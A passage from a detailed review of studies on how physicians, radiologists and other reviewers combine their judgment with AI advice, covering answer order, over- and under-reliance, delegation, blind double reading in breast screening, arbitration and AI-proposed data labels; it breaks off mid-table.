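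The 14 points also combine the harm done by bad advice with the lost benefit of good advice. Qazi and colleagues cannot separate the two because they had no group without AI. If physicians would score 75% on a case unaided and 85% with correct advice, a physician who recognised and ignored every planted error would still score 10 points lower than one with correct advice. Other research makes it likely that bad advice caused some of the loss. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below the unaided level. Explaining the AI's reasoning may not prevent this. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate even when the AI displayed visual explanations.

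Physicians who answer first seem harder to mislead. In the kidney trial, Bentegeac and colleagues report that only one of 69 correct first answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion from GPT-5. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because 69 is about the total number of correct first answers in the AI group and so seems to include cases where GPT-5 was also right and could not have misled anyone.

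The same trial more clearly shows the drawback of having physicians answer first. When they were wrong and GPT-5 was right, they corrected their answer in 85 of 178 cases (48%). The veterinary radiologists moved towards the AI far less often, in about 5% of disagreements, but the physicians still left 93 errors uncorrected with GPT-5's correct answer on screen. GPT-5 alone had the correct diagnosis in its top three in 77% of cases, about 20 percentage points more than the physicians it was advising.

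None of these trials varied both the order and the correctness of the advice. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) varied both with trainee teachers in China, who read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group answered before seeing the AI's recommendation and another answered afterwards, and half of the recommendations were wrong. The AI-first group could also review its answers, so a second look cannot explain the difference between the groups. The recommendations were fixed texts, so they could not shift towards the participants' answers.

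When the advice was misleading, the odds of a correct answer were 1.9 times as high in the human-first group (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 2.6). When the advice was correct, they were 0.82 times as high (0.60 to 1.13). That difference was not significant, but the data are compatible with a substantial loss as well as with none. The AI was wrong half the time, and the experiment with meal photographs suggested that answering first is less useful when the AI is more accurate.

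### Responsibility when physician and AI disagree

If physicians who answer first ignore too much good advice, a hospital could keep that order and try to change how they handle disagreements with the AI. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, July 2026) tested whether it helps to tell physicians who is responsible for the result. In the experiment, 96 physicians in China each diagnosed ten cases, giving their own diagnosis of each before seeing advice from GPT-5.2. If the AI's diagnosis differed, the system gave the physician the option to revise the first one.

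The four groups of 24 differed only in the message the system showed them about responsibility. The control group saw no message. The second group read that the physician was fully responsible, and the third read that the physician and the AI's developers were equally responsible. The fourth group had a "dynamic" allocation, in which a reminder about responsibility appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed.

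| Responsibility | Final diagnoses correct |
|---|---|
| No message | 59.2% |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% |
| Shared equally | 49.6% |
| Dynamic | 71.7% |

The dynamic group scored 12.5 points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval, 4.3 to 20.7), and its members' confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The equal group's lower score might be due to chance (p = 0.07). Full responsibility made no detectable difference. This casts doubt on the main safeguard in many organisations, a statement that the human reviewer is accountable for the final decision.

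The dynamic design would not work in an AI-first workflow, because the software can detect disagreement only if the physician has already recorded an answer.

It is less clear why the reminder helped. The dynamic and equal groups had similar accuracy before the advice. Both then revised their diagnoses about equally often, and more often than the control group, yet their final accuracy differed by 22 points. One group must have been much better at choosing which diagnoses to revise, or what to change them to, but the experiment did not measure how. Liu and Wu also don't report how often GPT-5.2 was right, so readers can't tell whether the reminder reduced over-reliance or under-reliance. The physicians faced no real liability and saw the reminder in at most ten cases. Liu and Wu acknowledge that it could lose its effect with repetition, as other medical alerts do.

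## Chest X-rays: when radiologists discount a more accurate AI

In the kidney trial, physicians who answered first left about half of their mistakes uncorrected when GPT-5 had the right diagnosis. This is a serious problem because human-first review relies on the physician to combine her answer with the AI's. If she does that badly, patients might be better off if either the physician or the AI decided each case alone. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed argument for this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, based on an experiment they first reported in 2023.

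### Switching the AI and the patient's history on and off

The participants were 227 professional radiologists, most of them from companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals. They diagnosed cases from a pool of 324 past patients of Stanford's health system. They always saw the X-ray, and the researchers varied whether they also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gave a probability for each abnormality and had no access to the history.

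For each abnormality, the radiologist used a slider to give the probability that it was present. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital read every case, with the patient's history but without the AI. An abnormality counted as present if the average of their probabilities was above 50%. Accuracy therefore means agreement with this panel, although the results held when the researchers kept only the cases on which the panel gave a clear answer.

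By this standard, CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their accuracy did not improve on average and they took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average effect was near zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The AI's predictions improved accuracy when they gave an abnormality a very low probability and reduced it when they gave an intermediate one. Accuracy also rose among radiologists who had been unsure and fell among those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. A perfect reasoner could not lose accuracy this way, because she could always ignore an uninformative prediction.

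### Counting the same shadow twice

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the losses to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading even though both were based on the same image.

An invented example shows how the second error works. One patient in five has pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 4. The radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without. By Bayes' rule, she should multiply the odds by four, which makes them even, or 50%. The AI's figure is also 50%. If it is based on the same shadow, it adds no information, and she should stay at 50%. If she treats it as independent evidence, she counts the shadow twice, multiplying by four again to reach odds of 4 to 1, or 80%.

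Now suppose the AI's 50% came from a faint sign elsewhere in the lung, which she had overlooked and which is related to the shadow only through the disease. Then 80% is correct. In a third version, the AI has picked up the shadow and also a detail that halves the odds, so its figure is 33%. This figure already includes all her evidence, so she should lower her estimate to 33%. But if she treats it as a separate opinion, she will take it as evidence for pneumonia and raise her estimate, because 33% is higher than the 20% she would expect for a patient she knew nothing about.

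To estimate how radiologists combine the two, the researchers fitted this equation:

log-odds with the AI = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log-odds without the AI

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the prediction is if the abnormality is present than if it is absent. A perfect reasoner has b and d equal to 1 and calculates the ratio after allowing for what she has already seen. For the radiologists, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. A model in which they ignored the overlap fitted far better than one in which they allowed for it. The last column of the table applies these estimates to the example.

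| Basis of the AI's figure | AI's figure | Correct conclusion | Overlap ignored, full weight | Overlap ignored, estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same shadow | 50% | 50% | 80% | 59% |
| A separate sign | 50% | 80% | 80% | 59% |
| The shadow and a detail against | 33% | 33% | 67% | 54% |

In the first two rows, the radiologist sees the same number on the screen, but the right response differs by 30 percentage points. Giving the AI too little weight wastes good evidence in the second row but limits the damage in the other two, so telling radiologists to trust the AI more could make some of their decisions worse. Underweighting alone cannot explain the third row, because a radiologist who allowed for the overlap would have moved down from 50%, but not far enough.

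According to the estimates, someone who ignores the overlap would move in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, the AI raised the average error by 0.042, compared with an overall average error of 0.22. In another 25.1%, where the theory predicts a benefit, error fell by 0.095. In the remaining 52.4%, where the theory allows either a benefit or a harm, error rose by 0.032. Weighted by frequency, the three changes add up to almost zero.

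Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) develop a general theory of this problem in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*. In their theory, the amount of overlap and the AI's ability together determine whether its advice helps or harms.

### One decision-maker per case

The alternative is delegation, in which either the radiologist or the AI handles each case alone. Agarwal and colleagues compared the AI alone, the radiologist alone and the radiologist with the AI at each level of the AI's prediction. When the AI predicted with confidence that an abnormality was absent, its advice helped the radiologists, but the AI alone did better than radiologists with its advice. When its prediction was uncertain, the radiologists did better than the AI, and its advice made them do worse. The radiologist and AI together were the best choice in few cases.

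How many cases should go to radiologists depends on what a missed diagnosis costs. If radiologists are paid about $10 a case and a miss costs less than $100, the AI should decide nearly every case. If a miss is extremely expensive, radiologists should be involved in about 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction.

This is an argument against having radiologists combine the AI's prediction with their own judgment, but their independent readings are still valuable. The researchers also calculated how well a simple formula could do by combining the AI's prediction with the probability a radiologist had given without seeing it. On a standard scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI alone scored 0.85 and the formula scored 0.88. The independent readings therefore contained information the AI lacked, which was lost when the radiologists combined the two themselves. A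 hospital could use such a formula to settle disagreements in a blind double analysis, but it would have to pay for a radiologist's time on every case, and radiologists might start exaggerating their probabilities to sway the result.

It would also need data on how the radiologists' predictions relate to the AI's. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that any fixed rule for turning several calibrated predictions into a yes-or-no decision will sometimes do worse than the least accurate party, unless the rule essentially always follows the same party.

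### Choosing a design from measurements

An organisation can't test every possible way to divide work between people and AI, so Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, propose measuring a single curve, V(x). This is the share of cases people decide correctly when the AI shows them probability x. The AI has to be calibrated, meaning that 70% of the statements it rates at 70% are true. Following the AI is then correct with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. If V(x) is lower than that, the AI should decide, and otherwise a person should.

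The researchers tried this on fact-checking, with 1,501 lay people who each judged 30 statements while seeing GPT-4o's probability. When the AI's probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they clearly improved on it. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they were less accurate than if they had copied the AI. The researchers used this relationship between the AI's probability and people's accuracy to predict how accurate several designs would be, then tested the designs on new participants.

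| Design | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 68.9% |
| Person sees the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident, person decides the rest unaided | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, person sees its probability on the rest | 74.9% |

The last two do not differ significantly, so nearly all the benefit came from dividing up the cases rather than from advice. Predictions from the first group's curve were within 1.6 percentage points of these results, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to choose a design without testing them all.

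The lay people combined the evidence poorly for a different reason, however. They gave the AI roughly the right weight but were far too confident in their own evidence. An organisation that wants to train its reviewers would have to find out which of these problems they have.

The division also becomes outdated quickly. When GPT-5.6 Sol with web access replaced GPT-4o, the AI's accuracy rose to 86.4% and the share of statements that should go to people fell from 45.5% to 13.9%. People were only slightly better even on those, so delegation gained almost nothing over the AI alone. The researchers calculated this from the old curve, without new participants. They then checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors by hand and found that the reference answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12, so Sol may be considerably more accurate than 86.4%.

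### From a meta-analysis to the JAMA essay

The pattern extends beyond X-rays and fact-checking. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone (95% confidence interval, 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did 0.46 better than people alone when people were more accurate than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

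In one of the experiments, an AI that was right 73% of the time helped people classify birds, raising their accuracy from 81% to 90%. An equally accurate AI for spotting fake hotel reviews raised people's accuracy from 55% to 69%, so they would have done better to copy its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment. Only three of the experiments tested dividing the work between people and AI in advance, too few to show whether that works better.

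*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the same studies, found that most of them did nothing to help people learn when to trust the AI, such as telling them how each case turned out. It found tentative evidence that the studies that did had better results. Such feedback may help, but it does not fully solve the problem. In the fact-checking experiment, people saw the correct answer after every statement and still did worse with the AI's advice than the AI did alone.

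In August 2026, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues made the argument to physicians in a JAMA essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They expect AI alone to surpass both physicians and physicians with AI at five tasks, including diagnosis and prescribing. Keeping physicians in the loop to correct the AI, they write, is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". They expect AI to be ready to work alone in some clinical workflows by 2030.

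They rely on the meta-analysis and on results like the 2024 trial in which GPT-4 alone far outscored the physicians using it. But when Everett and colleagues gave physicians a fixed procedure for similar cases, their scores came within two to five points of the AI's. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that nearly all the evidence comes from written or simulated cases, and that the essay makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. Some comparisons also put the physicians at a disadvantage. In one that Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes, they had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Two of the four authors have financial interests in a company that provides AI care. However, most of the studies used models that are now obsolete,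 so they probably understate what current models can do.

The American Medical Association replied that physicians have to stay involved. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). The American College of Physicians likewise wants AI to support decisions in ways that preserve physicians' judgment (*New ACP paper addresses ethical use of AI in medical practice*, 2026). These are reasonable positions on what patients need from a doctor and who should answer for mistakes, but they don't show that a physician who overrides a more accurate AI improves the diagnosis.

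### What delegation takes for granted

A better answer to the objection is that a hospital may not know how accurate its AI is. In the X-ray experiment, the AI's accuracy was known because five radiologists had read the cases without it. The test patients and CheXpert's training images both came from Stanford, so the AI might rank lower in a hospital with different scanners and patients.

The AI's accuracy also has to stay the same, or someone has to notice when it changes. Under delegation, a case reaches a person only if the AI is uncertain, so a confident mistake never does. Suppose an AI decides 6,000 X-rays and gets 2% of them wrong, or 120. The hospital then buys a new scanner, and the error rate rises to 10%, or 600, while the AI remains as confident as before. The radiologists review only the uncertain cases, so they don't notice the increase.

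A hospital can guard against this by having a radiologist read a random 5% of the AI's cases, 300 of the 6,000, without seeing its answers. If she is wrong on 10% of cases and her errors are independent of the AI's, she will disagree with it about 35 times before the change and 54 times after it. That increase is a clear warning, and the check takes far less work than having her read every case. The check depends on her reading the cases independently, because a radiologist who saw the AI's answers first would probably disagree less often and might miss the change.

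The hospital therefore needs its radiologists' independent judgment to monitor the AI, even if it rarely needs that judgment to decide a case, and it has to keep them in practice. Emanuel and colleagues cite the erosion of physicians' skills as a reason to let AI work alone, but that erosion would also leave fewer people able to tell whether the AI still works.

Random checks are much less likely to catch a systematic error that affects few patients. If the AI begins to miss a rare condition that one patient in 200 has, 30 of the 6,000 will go home undiagnosed, but the expected number of disagreements in the sample will rise only from 35 to 36. Planting known cases of the condition among the AI's X-rays would expose the fault, but only if someone had thought to test for that condition.

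## Breast screening: AI as a separate second reader

Hospitals usually have to pay extra to have a radiologist read X-rays without seeing the AI's answers. In most breast-screening programmes outside the United States, two people already read every mammogram, so an AI can replace one of them without either reader seeing the other's answer. This makes breast screening the largest practical test of blind double analysis and the arbitration it depends on.

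### How double reading works

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes the Swedish procedure, in which two radiologists separately classify each mammogram as normal or abnormal. If both call it normal, the woman gets a letter saying so. If either calls it abnormal, two radiologists, who may not be the original readers, discuss the images and decide whether to recall her for more tests. At the Stockholm hospital in the study, the readers flagged 7.4% of women, and 2.9% were recalled after discussion. Screening found cancer in only about one woman in 200, so the discussions mostly dismiss false alarms.

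British rules vary more. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined five screening services. Three sent only disagreements to arbitration, and two sent every case that either reader wanted to recall. In four of the five, the second reader could see the first reader's opinion. An AI that receives only the images may therefore be more independent of the first reader than the human second reader it replaces.

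### Trials that tested different things

AI can enter this procedure as an independent reader, as a triage tool that sorts mammograms by risk, or as an assistant that marks suspicious areas for the radiologist. Only an independent reader gives blind double analysis. Triage changes how many people look at an image, and marking suspicious areas is an AI-first design. Confusingly, "second reader" can also refer to a human-first design. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* (Gleeson, Revel and colleagues, 2023) explains that radiologists also use the term for software that shows its result once they have read the scan.

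Summaries often list the results of different studies together. For example, the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites the MASAI and PRAIM studies one after the other as evidence that AI improves screening, but the two studies used AI differently, and neither used it as a blind reader.

MASAI randomly assigned almost 106,000 Swedish women to ordinary double reading or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them. AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) gives the final results for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening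 and the next. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (ratio 0.88; 95% confidence interval, 0.65 to 1.18). Interval cancers are a useful measure because they include tumours that both the AI and the radiologists missed. But MASAI combined triage with marks on the image, so we can't tell which of them helped.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German sites, where radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI. The software had two functions. It tagged 57% of examinations as "normal" before the radiologist opened them (AI-first). If it rated an examination highly suspicious, it showed an alert only after the radiologist had judged the examination unsuspicious, so that the radiologist could reconsider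 (human-first). Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

The "normal" tags may have led radiologists to look less carefully and miss some cancers. Among examinations that the AI rated normal, screening found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 in the AI group and 2.3 in the control group, where no reader saw the tags. However, these rates are based on only 45 cancers in total, and radiologists may have chosen to use the AI on easier cases.

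GEMINI, a Scottish evaluation of 10,889 women, kept the AI's opinion hidden until routine double reading had finished. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff then reviewed 1,345 women whom the AI would have recalled and the readers had not. They recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 found by routine screening. Arbiters had already examined and cleared four of these 11 women.

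| Study | When radiologists saw the AI's result | Cancers found with AI | Cancers found without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD (Stockholm) | In the consensus discussion | 4.7 per 1,000 | 4.5 per 1,000 |
| MASAI | While reading | 29% more | – |
| PRAIM | "Normal" tags before reading, alerts after | 6.7 per 1,000 | 5.7 per 1,000 |
| GEMINI | After routine double reading | 10.7 per 1,000 | 9.7 per 1,000 |

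### What the blind reader added in Stockholm

ScreenTrustCAD, the trial by Dembrower and colleagues, is the closest to blind double analysis. Two radiologists and an AI each read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing one another's answers. If any of the three flagged a case, it went to a consensus discussion. The researchers could then work out what would have happened with other combinations of readers.

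| First readers | Women flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Screening found 4% more cancers when the AI replaced the second radiologist (95% confidence interval, 0% to 9%). The AI alone flagged 19 cancers and the second radiologist alone flagged eight, a net gain of 11. The AI and the radiologists therefore missed partly different cancers.

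For every 100,000 women, the change would save 100,000 readings and add 1,562 consensus discussions. Even if each discussion took as much of the radiologists' time as ten readings, the extra discussions would use less than a sixth of the time saved.

The row for AI alone supports the case for delegation, since the AI found almost as many cancers as two radiologists, with 47% fewer recalls. But radiologists still decided which of the women it flagged to recall, so the AI did not work entirely alone.

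The calculation also has a weakness, because radiologists had all three readings in the consensus discussions. When the AI and the second radiologist both flagged a cancer that the first had missed, the researchers credited it to "one radiologist and the AI". In a programme that had replaced the second radiologist, only the AI would have flagged the cancer, and the woman might not have been recalled, although just one radiologist would have cleared her.

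### Arbitration, where the blindness ends

Radiologists in Stockholm seem to have given less weight to a flag from the AI than to one from a colleague. The consensus discussions recalled 87 (4.6%) of the 1,898 women whom only the AI had flagged, and 19 of those 87 had cancer. They recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by one radiologist but not by the other or the AI, and only 3.4% of those recalled had cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*. Flags raised only by the AI led to a cancer diagnosis about twice as often as flags raised by only one radiologist (1% against 0.5%), but radiologists acted on them a third as often.

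This does not prove that the consensus readers should have recalled more of the women whom only the AI had flagged, because the 87 may have been the obvious cases, with little cancer among the rest. Dembrower and colleagues nevertheless think that the consensus readers were "nudged towards a negative decision" because they knew two other readers had seen nothing suspicious.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) studied arbitration directly. It replaced the historical second reader's decision with an AI's, using mammograms from two London centres with at least three years of follow-up. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases under each centre's usual rules. The study is part of the AIMS project, as is the work by Kelly and colleagues.

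The follow-up identified 371 women who had a normal result at the time but whose cancer appeared before or at the next screening. The AI and the first reader together had flagged 124 of them, while two human readers had flagged 51. After arbitration, only 31 of the 124 and 21 of the 51 remained, so the AI's large advantage in finding cancers early had nearly disappeared.

Prejudice alone does not explain the arbiters' decisions. They overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI, but in 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the cancer's location, the AI had marked the wrong place. An arbiter who looked there and found healthy tissue had good reason to dismiss the alarm. In 24 cases, however, the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else. The arbiters also rejected 2,307 false alarms from the AI. Otherwise, the programme would have recalled far too many healthy women.

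Simulations that leave out real arbiters can mislead. Kelly and colleagues calculated that an AI second reader would increase cancer detection by about 18% before arbitration. After real arbitration at two of the centres, Warren and colleagues found 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 7.6 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

Arbitration also takes time, and how much depends on local rules. Arbitrated cases rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the centre that arbitrated every recall. Part of the rise was probably because the AI, unlike the human second readers it replaced, worked without the first reader's opinion. Across their five services, Kelly and colleagues estimated 46% fewer screening readings, 60% more arbitration readings and 32% less reading time overall. In an earlier simulation, *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial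 intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (2023), the share of cases needing arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3%, but total workload still fell by 30% to 45%.

A badly set threshold can quickly increase that burden. In 2023, Kelly and colleagues ran their AI silently at two services, using thresholds based on older images. It flagged 11% to 12% of women for recall, while the first human readers flagged 4% to 5%. The researchers had to adjust the thresholds after about two weeks.

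A programme could hide from arbiters which reader flagged a case. Warren and colleagues could not, because the AI's marks appeared on the images and the human readers' opinions on paper, but showing both as identical boxes would solve that. But knowing the source can be useful. This AI did not compare mammograms with earlier ones, so an arbiter who saw that a spot had not changed in years could sensibly give the AI's flag less weight. As a compromise, arbiters could record their own reading before learning who had flagged the case, although none of these studies tested this.

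### Second readers who follow an AI

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the second reader sees the first reader's marks. The second reader's position resembles an arbiter's, unlike in blind double analysis. Four radiologists each read the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. For each woman, the researchers randomly chose whether the marks came from an AI or a radiologist, and whether to reveal which. All marks appeared as identical boxes.

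The final decision was correct for 80.8% of breasts when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did. But after adjusting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were 2.14 times as high when the AI read first (95% confidence interval, 1.45 to 3.15). The second readers were better at correcting the AI's errors than their colleagues', but the AI made more errors. It was correct for 74.0% of breasts, compared with 84.5% for the human first readers.

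An example with invented figures shows how both results can be true. Suppose that human first readers are wrong on 150 of 1,000 breasts and the AI is wrong on 300. Second readers correct 40% of the human errors (odds of 2 to 3) and 57% of the AI's errors (odds of 4 to 3). The odds of correcting an error are twice as high after the AI, but 129 of its errors remain, compared with 90 of the human ones. If the second readers change none of the correct readings, final accuracy is 87% after the AI and 91% after a person.

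The odds ratio also doesn't show how the results differed by type of error. Sossavi and colleagues attribute the better corrections mainly to false alarms. The AI and the human first readers had found almost the same share of cancers (83.6% and 84.3%), but the final share was 85.2% after the AI and 90.7% after a person. With only 95 cancers, this gap may be due to chance, but it fits the London and Stockholm results, in which radiologists were sceptical of the AI's alarms and rejected some correct ones.

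Revealing the first reader's identity seemed to help second readers correct errors. They corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew the identity and 13.6% when they did not (p = 0.03), which is an argument against hiding the source from arbiters. However, knowing that the experiment contained many cancers apparently changed how they read. They would have recalled 17% to 21% of women in an ordinary screening population, compared with about 3% in Stockholm.

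### When the AI's marks are on the screen

Radiologists who see the AI's opinion during their own reading are much easier to mislead. In an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to standard categories of suspicion. With each mammogram, the researchers showed them a category that supposedly came from an AI. It was right for the first ten images, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. Inside Precision Medicine reported that inexperienced radiologists chose the right category almost 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and less than 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 45.5%.

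These falls may overstate the harm from incorrect advice because they include the lost benefit of correct advice, as did the fall in the trial that planted errors in GPT-4o's advice. A July 2026 study by Yan Chen and colleagues gives a better idea of the harm because the same ten readers first worked unaided. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that, on cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. Eye-tracking also showed that readers paid slightly less visual attention to these images. There were only 14 such cancers, and no group repeated the readings without AI, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

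AI marks can also change how readily radiologists flag a case, even when most individual changes to their decisions are sensible. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists carried out double reading and consensus for 758 women, half of whom had cancer, first without AI and then with it at least six weeks later.

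| Reading | Share of cancers recalled | Share of healthy women not recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Experiment, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Experiment, with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone, before any consensus | 69% | 96% |

When the radiologists could see the AI's output, their balance between missed cancers and false alarms moved closer to the AI's. They withdrew 168 individual flags and added only six. About two-thirds of the withdrawals were correct. After consensus, they recalled 71 fewer healthy women and 23 fewer women with cancer. Nobody had asked the radiologists to make this trade-off, though some programmes might accept it in a real screening population, where healthy women vastly outnumber those with cancer.

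The table also shows the effect of prevalence. When half the women had cancer, radiologists flagged possible cancer far more often than the original readers had on the same images. A triage system that gives radiologists a batch of high-risk mammograms may have a similar effect, even if it never shows them a score.

### Two limits of checking twice

A second check adds less if each checker relies on the other. Psychologists call this social loafing. Dietlind Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which participants monitored an automated system alongside other tasks, either alone or with a partner. People with a partner made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even when their results were combined, two partners did no better than one person working alone. The loss disappeared when participants expected feedback on their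 own performance.

Working with a machine can have a similar effect. In a 2023 experiment by Cymek, Anna Truckenbrodt and Linda Onnasch, 42 people inspected images of circuit boards for defects. For half of them, a robot had inspected the images first. Late in the task, after seeing that the robot was reliable, those working with it found an average of 3.3 of five defects, while those working alone found 4.2. Both groups spent about the same amount of time looking.

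Blinding does not prevent this, since a radiologist can relax merely from knowing that an AI will read the same mammogram. The screening studies provide little evidence about this risk, because in Stockholm a second radiologist still read every mammogram, and Warren and colleagues used first readings from years before the AI existed. A programme that replaces a reader with AI should therefore track each remaining radiologist's missed cancers and tell her about them. Cymek's results suggest that expecting individual feedback might be enough to keep her attentive.

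The other limit is that two careful, independent readers can miss the same thing, and when they agree, nobody arbitrates. Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, measured this with 6,904 photographs of the back of the eye. They simulated blind double reading by an AI and a specialist, with another specialist's independent label settling disagreements. For macular degeneration, a disease on which specialists often disagree, this procedure corrected 64% to 94% of the AI's false alarms but only 3% to 30% of its misses, depending on which specialists took part. Correcting a miss required both specialists to see the disease, and they often overlooked the same cases as the AI. For diabetic eye disease, the procedure corrected about half of the misses.

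Daily disagreement rates do not reveal errors that the human readers and the AI both make, so a programme needs to follow up the patients they all cleared. In breast screening, interval cancers provide this information, but only after months or years.

### Blind verification of fingerprints

Forensic laboratories faced the same loss of independence before AI. When a fingerprint examiner decides that a print from a crime scene matches a suspect's, a second examiner verifies the match, traditionally knowing the first conclusion. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, and the examiners who checked the match confirmed it. Itiel Dror and colleagues later gave each of five examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years before, but said the prints were from the Mayfield case. Four of the five no longer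 called their pair a match. In blind verification, the laboratory withholds the first conclusion from the second examiner. Bradford Ulery and colleagues (2011) tested 169 examiners on prints from known sources and found that independent second examinations would have caught all the false matches and most of the missed matches. But if a laboratory sends only matches for verification, the second examiner can guess the first conclusion, so the laboratory also has to send cases where the first examiner found no match.

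## Annotators who see a model's label before giving their own

If the five radiologists who set the correct answers for the chest X-rays had seen CheXpert's predictions first, the AI would probably have scored higher without being any better. Developers of AI systems run this risk whenever they need correct answers. They usually pay people, called annotators, to label examples, for instance by marking which comments are abusive. Beck (2025) explains in *Improving Annotation Quality* that developers typically train a model on most of the labels and hold back the rest to test it. If the labels contain a systematic error, the model learns it and then scores better on the test for repeating it.

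Labelling is slow, so developers often have a model propose each label and a person confirm or correct it. This AI-first design is called pre-annotation. *DALL* (2026) notes that people increasingly check models' labels instead of writing their own. In one careful example, *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) checked every tag that models had proposed for 257 papers against the text, and also looked for tags the models had missed.

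The practice is older than language models. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that the people who labelled ImageNet, a collection of images long used to train and test image classifiers, saw one proposed label per image and said whether it fitted. An annotator could therefore agree that a photograph showed a desk without mentioning the computer on it. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) relabelled part of the collection by showing people an average of 7.4 candidate labels per image, drawn from several models and the original label.

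### Checking emissions figures

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how well people check an AI's answers, using a task with known correct answers. The 2,784 participants, recruited online in the United States, each saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table appeared beside a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and participants said whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they could choose the errors.

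The researchers varied three things at random. Half the participants had to type the right value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to click "incorrect". The first three figures were all right for some participants and all wrong for others. Half the participants could win a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. The researchers measured performance on the other seven tables, where four of the figures were wrong.

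| Fault in the AI's figure | Participants who accepted it |
|---|---|
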